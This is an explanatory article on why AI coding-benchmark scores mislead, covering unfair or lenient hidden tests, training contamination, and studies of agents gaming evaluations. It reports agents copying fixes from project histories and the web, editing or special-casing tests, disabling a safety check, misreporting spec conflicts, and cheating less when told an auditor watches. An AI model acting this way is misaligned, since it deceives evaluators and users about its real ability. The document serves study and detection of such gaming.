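Figures from AI companies' own work seem to support this caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that real work is far messier than benchmarks. That probably explains part of the gap, but the comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements,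 and the companies may have timed and graded their tasks differently.

METR's update includes some work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff, who design such tests professionally, found none of the designs useful.

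## How do flawed tests and memorised answers distort scores?

Hidden tests can fail correct code or pass faulty code, which makes a score misleading even though the model did nothing improper. A score can also be too high because of contamination, meaning the model was trained on the tasks or their answers. The two problems are connected because a model that has memorised the original answer can pass a test that is unfair to every other model.

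### Tests that reject correct work

Suppose the booking program's developers fixed the overlap check by moving the comparison into a new function called `slots_clash`, and wrote a test that calls this function. An agent that instead changes both `<=` signs to `<` also fixes the bug, but it fails the test because its program has no function called `slots_clash`.

Benchmarks in the SWE-bench format are prone to rejecting correct solutions because developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. For example, one task is to make the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import but the task description never mentions. If an agent chooses another name, the tests stop with an error before checking any diagrams.

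The example comes from an audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as in pylint. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one change to the algebra library SymPy had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

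The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, not to all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose tasks that a capable model often failed, and unfair tests can cause such failures, so flawed tasks were probably overrepresented. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the share of tasks in the full set with overly strict tests. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and hidden tests, and asked whether a reasonable correct fix could fail. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks whose status was already known, the two models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. Those were clear cases,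 so the models may make more mistakes on borderline ones.

Their results also show how much OpenAI's choice of tasks mattered. The two models flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

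An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. Agents investigated each task by running its code and tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

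These percentages refer to the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%. They may still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Some flaws, such as tests that check too little, raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers named such tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 7.7% of the whole set. By the engineers' count, the figure is at least 14%. The model may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed the unstated requirements, or remembered them.

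### Do unfair tests change the ranking?

Strict tests make scores too low, and they can also distort the ranking if they fail some models more than others. Aggarwal and Hu found that rankings could change a lot. They had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, and kept a new version only if the unrepaired code still failed and the developers' fix still passed. They then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions, and 61% passed.

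Loosening any test will let some wrong patches pass. To see how many, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. The difference between 29% and 61% suggests that many of the flagged tests were unfair, but some of the 61% are probably wrong patches.

If all those patches counted as correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit. Unfair tests matter more when the models being compared have close scores, because a few tasks can then move a model several places.

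### Why better descriptions can give away the answer

Adding the missing requirements to the task description makes the test fair, but it can also reveal what the agent was supposed to discover. For example, adding "an interval excludes its end point" to the booking task would tell the agent the fact it was meant to find.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes a SWE-Bench Pro task that asks for a function in the automation tool Ansible to choose a language setting. The tests are fair only if the task description gives the function's name, its location and how to call it. A fuller hint also named the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, and was 13 times as long.

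The extra detail may not be needed. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks when the hints revealed names that the code and tests had to share, an average of 1.2 per task. It solved 70.2% to 72.5% with broader hints, which revealed between 4.8 and 17.2 names. The model attempted each task only once per set-up, so the small differences could be due to chance.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) followed a similar principle when they repaired the benchmark. If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the developers' fix had added, the description had to state that behaviour but not how to program it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then wrote a solution from the new description. The researchers kept the revision only if that solution passed.

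They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the tasks. Of the repairs, 228 mainly concerned the grading set-up, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests instead of the relevant ones, so 66% is not the share of tasks that were unfair. The main problem in about 19% of the original tasks was an unstated requirement.

### Tests that accept wrong work

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily tests accept a wrong solution. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a patch that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The first version of the study, from June 2026, reported that this worked on 14 tasks, or 28.6%.

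Rajan later ran the patches alongside the developers' fixes and found that three of those tasks had accepted only the real fix, which lowered the rate to 22.4%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 writing the patches, the rate averaged 57.8%. Some of these patches differ from the fix in ways that may not matter, but in 21.8% of tasks the difference showed up on an input that the issue describes.

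These figures show how many tasks have tests that a model can pass with a wrong solution if it tries to. They don't show how often agents' wrong solutions pass in practice, because most agents are trying to solve the task, and this model also saw the tests and part of the developers' fix.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often agents pass with wrong solutions by examining 4,487 passing attempts from five benchmarks. For each attempt, an agent looked for a requirement that the patch might break and wrote a test for it. The test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task description required the tested behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the attempts were wrong.

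One of them came from a DeepSWE task about assigning new values to a list, including in reverse order. The patch worked when the values came from another list, as they did in the hidden tests. If a program assigned a list to itself in reverse, the patch overwrote some values before reading them.

| Benchmark | Tasks whose tests a model could fool (Rajan) | Passing attempts judged wrong (Yao and colleagues) |
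|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% of 49 | 7.6% of 805 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23% of 100, after the repairs | 29.2% of 751, before the repairs |
| DeepSWE | 8.0% of 112 | 43.5% of 2,848 |

The benchmark that was easiest to fool had the fewest wrong passes, and the one that was hardest to fool had the most. The exact figures in the first column aren't comparable because the methods differed between benchmarks. A long task has many requirements, and an agent can miss one without trying to fool the tests. DeepSWE's tasks are long, and its tests evidently don't check every requirement, even though people wrote them specifically for the benchmark.

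The 43.5% depends heavily on what counts as wrong. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches by five leading models. On requirements stated in the instructions, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution, which is close to Yao and colleagues' result. Rajan then had models judge whether the differences were real mistakes, and only 12 patches (0.9%) were judged wrong in every review. Rajan intends this as a lower limit. The reviewers dismissed some differences as harmless and were unsure about others. The share of passes that a user would consider wrong is probably between 0.9% and roughly 40%, but neither study narrows it down much.

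The same issue affects SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), new tests overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed, compared with 7.6% in the study by Yao and colleagues. *SWE-Proof* counts a test if it distinguishes the patch from the developers' fix. Yao and colleagues also require the task description to call for the behaviour being tested, which may explain much of the gap.

### Asking a model what it remembers

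OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of these tasks involves the web framework Django, and its tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. A model without that information could have written a good solution and still failed the tests.

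OpenAI then tested three models for contamination: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-5 receives a task's identification number and description, along with the developers' fix and tests.
2. It questions the other model for up to 15 turns, and changes its approach according to the answers.
3. After each turn, a judge model rates how much the other model has revealed about the task that was not in the questions.
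4. If the rating is "strong", another judge checks that GPT-5 did not give the answer away.

People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published. Given only a task's number, Gemini produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Such answers are hard to explain unless the models saw this material during training.

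The models' recitations don't show how much the exposure raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, and a model may remember a fix that it could have written anyway. For example, GPT-5.2 recited a fix that stops Django from searching its database when a login has no username. A competent programmer could write that fix from the description, since it just makes the function return early if the username or password is missing.

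Even a patch identical to the developers' fix does not prove that the model memorised it. When Rajan asked Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches without showing it the fixes, 28 of the 91 patches that passed matched the developers' fix. The model described one as "Early return on missing credentials (issue's suggestion)". Memory could explain some of these matches, but a small bug may also have only one obvious repair.

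A model that recalls nothing when prompted may still be contaminated. The tester may not have found the right prompt, or the model may know which file to change without being able to recite the change. OpenAI's tests may also have missed memories that surface during reasoning, as when GPT-5.2 remembered `edit_only` while working on the task, because the models it tested answer without extended reasoning.

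### Comparing old and new tasks

If a model does much better on tasks from before its training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends, it may have seen the answers. But the newer tasks could simply be harder. A second model with a later cut-off helps to separate these explanations. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Tasks from 2025 | Tasks from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained on data up to the end of 2025 | 70% | 55% |
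| B, trained on data up to the end of 2026 | 72% | 70% |

Model A's score falls by 15 points from the old tasks to the new ones, while Model B's falls by only two, so harder tasks alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Contamination could explain it, but so could B being better at the kinds of task that became common in 2026. Equal scores on old and new tasks would not rule out contamination, because the new tasks might be easier and hide its effect.

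Real results are mixed, since models scored higher on older bugs in TestExplora but not consistently so in Active-SWE.

Someone with access to a model's training data can check whether it overlaps with a test, but outsiders can seldom see what a leading model learned from. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that compared the problems in HumanEval and a similar benchmark with training data. Models did better on the problems most similar to that data, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. However, problems that resemble a lot of public code may also be easier.

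### Disguising the project

Evaluators can also change the task so that a memorised answer is less useful. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing how the programs behave. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the parts near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most.

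The disguise could have made the tasks harder even for a model that had never seen them. To check, Chen and colleagues applied the same disguise to tasks created after the models' release. Scores stayed about the same, although the agents needed more steps. This is good evidence that familiarity with the tasks raised the scores on SWE-bench Verified.

It does not show that the models remembered the fixes, because a programmer who knows Django well would also be slower if somebody renamed everything in it. The comparison with newer tasks can't fully settle this, because the models may know those projects less well and so would lose less from the renaming.

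If a model's score stayed the same after the names in the code were changed, that would not rule out memorisation. The model might have memorised the idea behind a fix, such as "return early if the username is missing", and be able to apply it whatever the names are.

### New and private code

The most direct protection against memorised answers is to test models on code they can't have seen, such as DeepSWE's newly written tasks or Real-SWE's private code. Newly written tasks are safe only until models train on them, and they can also resemble old ones.

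Tests built from private code can stay useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust that nobody leaked the code. To test a model that runs on an AI company's computers, the evaluator also has to send the company the code, so the tasks stay secret only if the company doesn't keep them for training.

Neither approach makes the tests more accurate. Yao and colleagues judged a far higher share of passing solutions to be wrong on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Verified, which is heavily contaminated.

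### Publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes that nobody publish a coding leaderboard without an audit trail. Each score would come with an account of:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which details the tests require without stating them
- what the evaluators did to prevent leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- the score on a cleaner subset, if there is one

The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check at all. Ganhotra points out that AI companies already know about some of these problems. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic reported that its own checks had flagged some problems in three benchmarks. But readers can't tell from such notes which tasks to exclude. OpenAI published the results of its audits without saying which verdict each task received, so others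 can't recalculate their scores.

Dan and colleagues needed 23 engineers and 404 hours to review the 200 tasks flagged by their last two automated audits, or about two hours per task. Auditing with models is cheaper. Judging from the savings that Yao and colleagues report for a shorter method, their full audit of three benchmarks cost about $26,000, or $9 per passing attempt. The shorter method cost $4,037 and caught 72% of the same wrong passes, but the full audit confirmed fewer than half of the shorter method's rejections.

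Automatic repairs to a benchmark's tests also need checking. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. A benchmark that adopted such tests unchecked would mark correct patches as wrong.

Benchmarks need repeated audits, because stronger agents run into flaws that weaker ones never reached. Rajan found that a model could still fool the tests for 23 of 100 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro after the repairs. Each round of repairs also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

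Repairing a benchmark may show that models can already solve nearly all of it. Claude Opus 5 completed 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. It may have had a small advantage, because the researchers had used its failures to help decide which tasks to repair. But Kimi K3, which they did not use in that audit, completed 97.5%.

Publishing a list of the unstated requirements can also spoil the test, because the list reveals what the hidden tests check and may end up in future models' training data. Evaluators could give the list only to independent auditors and publish the totals, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

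## How can an evaluator tell that a score was gamed?

Faulty tests and memorised answers can distort a score even if the model does nothing improper. An agent can also inflate its score through what it does during the test. Suppose an agent has to repair the booking program's overlap check, and the evaluator has accidentally left the corrected file on the same computer. If the agent copies that file, the hidden tests pass, just as they would if it had read the documentation and worked out the rule about end points.

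Copying the file is a form of gaming, which means getting a score by bypassing the ability the evaluator wants to measure. It produces an unearned pass, where the agent passes a task it did not solve by legitimate work. Lenient tests can also produce unearned passes by accepting an honest mistake, so an evaluator who finds one still has to work out how it happened.

### Three ways to game a coding test

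Answer retrieval means looking up the known fix during the test. Benchmarks made from old bugs are especially vulnerable because the fix is public. It may even be on the agent's computer, because evaluators rewind the project to an earlier commit but its history can still contain later ones. Newly written tasks, like those in DeepSWE, have no public fix to find.

Interference with the grader means changing whatever decides the score, for example by editing a test so that it expects the wrong answer.

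An agent can also fit its work to the tests it can see, without changing the grader. For example, it could make the overlap check return false for the pair of meetings in the test, (1,2) and (2,3), but leave the check broken for every other back-to-back pair.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found examples of all three in late 2025, when it used a language model to search the records of its own past evaluations. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed two after reading a newer version of the project's code. The smaller o4-mini passed five with code tailored to the tests. In one of those five, a safety check was stopping the program with an error, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the cause. Several models edited the test files but gained nothing because the evaluators restored the originals before grading.

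People confirmed each case of successful gaming, though the search may have missed others. Successes were rare, and failed attempts were much more common. A failed attempt doesn't raise the score, but it suggests that the same model would game a less secure test.

### A jump of 20 points in a weekend

Sometimes the first sign of gaming is a score that looks too good. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found that a model in training had gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the staff were suspicious because the model had not improved on other benchmarks. The staff soon found that it was copying fixes from the projects' histories.

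Poolside removed the later commits, but then found agents looking for the fixes on GitHub. With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, other hosting sites and the registries that distribute finished software, though not all of these searches succeeded. Poolside couldn't cut off internet access because some benchmarks require the agent to download files. An instruction not to copy existing solutions reduced the gaming in early tests but didn't end it.

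A jump is useful as a warning, but a model that has gamed a benchmark from the start may never show one.

### Closing off the answers and testing again

Evaluators can measure the effect of answer retrieval by running a benchmark twice, once as usual and once with the known fixes out of reach. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, published such a comparison in June 2026. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to approved software registries.

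On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest reasoning setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Sealing also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages. The table shows five of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Jain lists.

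| Model and setting | Score with open access | Sealed score | Rank with open access | Sealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

Cursor also had a model audit 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, without showing it which ones had passed. The auditing model classified 63% of the passes as cases where the agent had retrieved the fix. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all the attempts and in the project's history in 9%.

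Those passes make up about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), yet the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor sealed the test. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. An audit shows how a model got its passes, but a sealed rerun is needed to show how many depended on looking up the answer. Neither rules out contamination, because a model can still reproduce a fix from its training data when it can't look it up.

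Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, and it promotes its own benchmark, made from non-public code, as a better alternative. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the study more believable.

Closing access can also remove legitimate help. Programmers read documentation online and look through a project's history to learn why somebody wrote a line, so some of the drop could come from losing these sources. The tiny change for Opus 4.6 suggests that they didn't help that model much, though a stronger model might make better use of them. Evaluators can limit the problem by removing only the later commits, as Poolside did, so the agent can still read the earlier history.

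A sealed test environment may still have gaps. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, hid the repository's history and blocked GitHub, and warns that stronger models may find other ways to game the test. Cursor left software registries open because projects need them, but a registry may offer a later release that contains the fix.

Blocking all access to the answer doesn't stop agents from looking for it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave models 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with no internet access and no later commits. Nearly every model still searched for the answer in at least some attempts, mostly on the hardest tasks. Models typically began searching after an honest attempt had stalled, looking first in the project's history and then across the rest of the computer.

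Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work. The study's most serious category also includes some actions that can be innocent, such as listing the installed software. Still, the study shows why evaluators can't take a sealed score as evidence that a model wouldn't game an unsealed test.

### Reading what the agent did

A trajectory, the full record of an attempt, can show how the agent reached its answer. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined the records of 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They work for Scale AI, the company that made SWE-Bench Pro. Each attempt went through up to four steps:

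1. A program flagged possible signs of gaming, such as use of the project's history, visits to outside websites or access to files used in grading.
2. A language model read the attempt and judged whether the pass was legitimate, unearned, or unearned because of a violation, meaning deliberate gaming.
3. A second model argued the opposite side. If the first judge had cleared the attempt, the second looked for a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first had called it unearned, the second tested whether the evidence held up.
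4. If the two disagreed, another model decided. Disagreements changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

The judges could call a pass a violation only if the record showed that the agent had bypassed or deceived the evaluation in a specific way, and that this affected the grade or was intended to. The record also had to show that the agent did so knowingly, unless the act was deceptive in itself.

One violation came from a task that revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent invented a number for its calculation that happened to produce those characters. In another case, an agent wrote all seven tests a task asked for but put them in the wrong file. Luo and colleagues counted that pass as unearned but not as a violation, because nothing suggested the agent was trying to fool the grader.

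The next table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro. For each developer, it covers tasks that the compared models had passed. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation.

| Model | Attempts per task | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
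| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | 0 (0%) |

In most of the violations, a model retrieved the answer from the project's history. Violation rates were far lower on most of the other benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations in 13% of the tasks it passed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks carried out in a terminal, and in 4% of those it passed on a benchmark for writing tests. How often a model games a benchmark therefore depends heavily on the opportunities the benchmark gives it to do so.

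The fall in the newest models' rates could partly be a selection effect, because the audit covered only passes. If a model stops retrieving an answer and then fails the task, the task drops out of the calculation instead of counting as an honest result. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the compared tasks that Fable 5 passed, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%. Selection therefore explains only about seven points of the drop from Fable 5's 73% to Fable 5.1's 11%.

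The models also didn't all have the same access to the internet or to project histories, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better behaviour. The Claude and OpenAI models ran in different harnesses and on different tasks. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, and therefore three chances to commit a violation. With equal attempts, the rise to Fable 5 would probably be even steeper.

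Another benchmark suggests that the low rates are not just due to blocked access. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately left the fix in the project's history and recorded whether agents looked for it. Claude Fable 5.1 looked for it on 10% of the software tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on none. But across all ten categories, which include mathematics, writing and board games, their average cheating scores were 46% and 47%. These models seem to have mostly stopped taking fixes from project histories without giving up other shortcuts.

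To check the judges in the Scale AI study, two of the authors independently labelled 39 attempts. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 cases (87%), but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. Because both put nearly every case in the same category, they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance, and their actual agreement was only a quarter of the way from 83% to 100%.

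The published figures imply that both people called 33 of the 39 passes unearned and only one legitimate. The judges matched the human labels in all 31 cases where the two people also agreed on whether there had been a violation. This agreement supports the judges' findings that passes were unearned, but it hardly tests whether they missed gaming in the passes they judged legitimate.

Reviewers can miss gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark described below, provides attempts that are known to be gamed. Language models that reviewed these attempts caught 86% to 89% of them on short contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real projects.

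An evaluator needs a record of an agent's actions, because the agent's own account may not match what it did. In one of Phan and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a work assessment. It reasoned that looking at a colleague's submission would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in its next step.

Developers can also look for signs of gaming in a model's internal activity, which outside evaluators usually can't see in commercial models. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a small model's internal activity as it wrote code, to recognise attempts at gaming whether or not they succeeded. Their best detector, which also examined the finished files, scored a gamed attempt higher than an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time. But their prompts had encouraged the model to take shortcuts, which it rarely did otherwise,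 so the detector may do worse on a stronger model that games a test unprompted.

### Setting a trap

An evaluator can avoid interpreting a trajectory by setting a task that nobody can pass honestly. Suppose the booking program's documentation says that an interval excludes its end point, but a visible test expects (1,2) and (2,3) to overlap. A correct program fails that test, so an agent that passes it must have changed the test or written code that breaks the documented rule.

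ImpossibleBench consists of such tasks. A language model altered tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, either by changing one expected answer or adding a check that contradicts an existing one. The SWE-bench tasks were then checked to confirm that neither the original code nor the developers' fix could pass. The agents could read and edit the tests, and the prompt told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task description.

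GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test answer had been changed, but only 2.9% of the contest problems altered in the same way. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but not from writing code that treated the test's input as a special case. *ImpossibleBench* reports that hiding the tests nearly eliminated the gaming, but models also did worse on the original tasks.

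Evaluators also need to check the traps themselves. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the alterations had broken the test files in 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and in 66 of the 348 with a contradictory check. Some of these files could no longer run. When a test file is broken, a model might fail even if it tried to game the test, or it might edit the file legitimately, to repair it.

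Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested newer models on 20 small Python tasks of the same type. They gave each model 120 attempts, varying the pressure in the prompt and sometimes mentioning a human auditor. They also recorded whether an agent that satisfied the bad test clearly explained the conflict in its report.

| Model | Satisfied the contradictory test | Clearly explained the conflict when it did |
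|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 23 of 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 70 of 83 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 30 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 |

The models behind these percentages differed in how openly they reported breaking the specification. Kimi usually told the user that it had broken the specification and asked for the test to be corrected. Gemini never clearly explained the conflict, and in about half of its reports it implied that the code followed the specification.

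The prompt was also ambiguous, because it told agents to follow the specification but said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added to the prompt that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models gamed the test in 280 attempts. Much of the gaming in their study therefore seems to have come from models choosing between two conflicting instructions. Conflicting instructions can't explain all of ImpossibleBench's results, since GPT-5 often passed tests there despite a clear instruction to stop.

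*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reused ImpossibleBench problems with a rule against bypassing the tests, and let agents write "ABORT" and explain why they couldn't finish.

Phan and colleagues argue that an obviously impossible task may lead an agent to treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it. They tested this with a chess task in which agents could secretly consult a chess program. When the prompt set the hopeless goal of beating the best chess programs, GPT-6 Astra consulted the program in 90% of games. The rate fell to 15% when one sentence was changed to mention "other players" instead.

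CheatBench uses tasks that appear possible but also offer a forbidden shortcut. Agents often took the shortcut, but a low cheating score shows only that an agent did not take the shortcuts the evaluators had planted. GPT-6 Sol cheated on every creative-writing task but on none of the software tasks.

### When does looking something up count as cheating?

If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can work out a repair, copied fixes make the score misleading even if the model did nothing wrong. It seems unfair to say that a model cheated by searching for an existing fix if the benchmark allows internet access and no rule forbids the search, since a programmer who did the same would usually be helping their employer.

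CAISI's test is whether the agent used information that would be unavailable in the situation the benchmark imitates. For example, the first programmer to fix a bug could read the documentation but couldn't copy a fix that hadn't been written yet. This test settles many cases, but not all. In a Terminal-Bench task about generating images by simulating light, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues don't call this cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill.

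Researchers also define gaming differently. Gui considers it honest for an agent to look through a project's whole history as a routine step, even if it comes across later commits, and objects only when the agent deliberately searches for them. Gui also considers it honest to recall a fix from training, although this can inflate a score just as much as looking the fix up.

A clear rule makes violations easier to judge, but it changes what the test measures. Adding "Don't cheat!" to CheatBench's prompts lowered GPT-6 Astra's average score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. With the warning, the benchmark partly measures whether a model obeys instructions. Users also rarely list everything an agent must not do, so Phan and colleagues leave some expectations unstated. An evaluator who only wants a fair coding score can simply state the rule.

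### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave well in a test because it suspects that someone is watching. Old bugs can reveal that a task is a test. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with the copy of the program already on its computer. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

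Suspicion increased gaming in this case, but it can also reduce it. When Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every file change, Kimi K3 satisfied the bad test in 26 of 60 attempts, compared with 57 of 60 without the warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's hardly changed. The registered plan did not include these comparisons between models, so they need repeating.

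In CheatBench, agents cheated in 75% of the attempts in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion makes cheating more likely, because an agent that has found the bait has both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat. Agents may also have suspicions that they never write down. If a model games few tests, an evaluator can't be sure it would behave the same way in ordinary work.

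### Repairing the task and the score

Once an audit has found a gamed task and the evaluator has closed the loophole, repeating the agent's recorded actions can confirm that they no longer work, but it can't rule out other loopholes. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the fix in the project's history, and the recorded actions then failed. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere on the computer, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed the copy, two models made four attempts each, with one legitimate pass in total and no further leaks.

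Fresh attempts also show whether models can still solve the task without cheating. In a task about describing a robot's structure, three models had downloaded the answer from different places, so the researchers blocked the internet instead of individual sites. Each model then tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed. Luo and colleagues tested their repair method on only three tasks, and a few attempts without cheating can't prove that no other way to cheat exists.

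The evaluator still has to decide what to do with the original score. Counting gamed attempts as passes makes it too high. Counting them as failures can make it too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without gaming them, as Opus 4.8 apparently could. Leaving them out removes many of the hardest tasks, because agents are most likely to look for the answer on those.

METR faced this choice when it estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, counting the gamed attempts as successes increased the estimate about tenfold, to more than 270 hours of human work. Leaving them out made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR said it considered none of the figures a robust measurement.

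## How many bugs, projects and runs does a fair comparison need?

Even if no model games the test and every grade is right, the worse model can score higher. The bugs may happen to suit it, or the better model may have a bad run. An evaluator can use standard statistical methods to work out how much of a lead could be luck.

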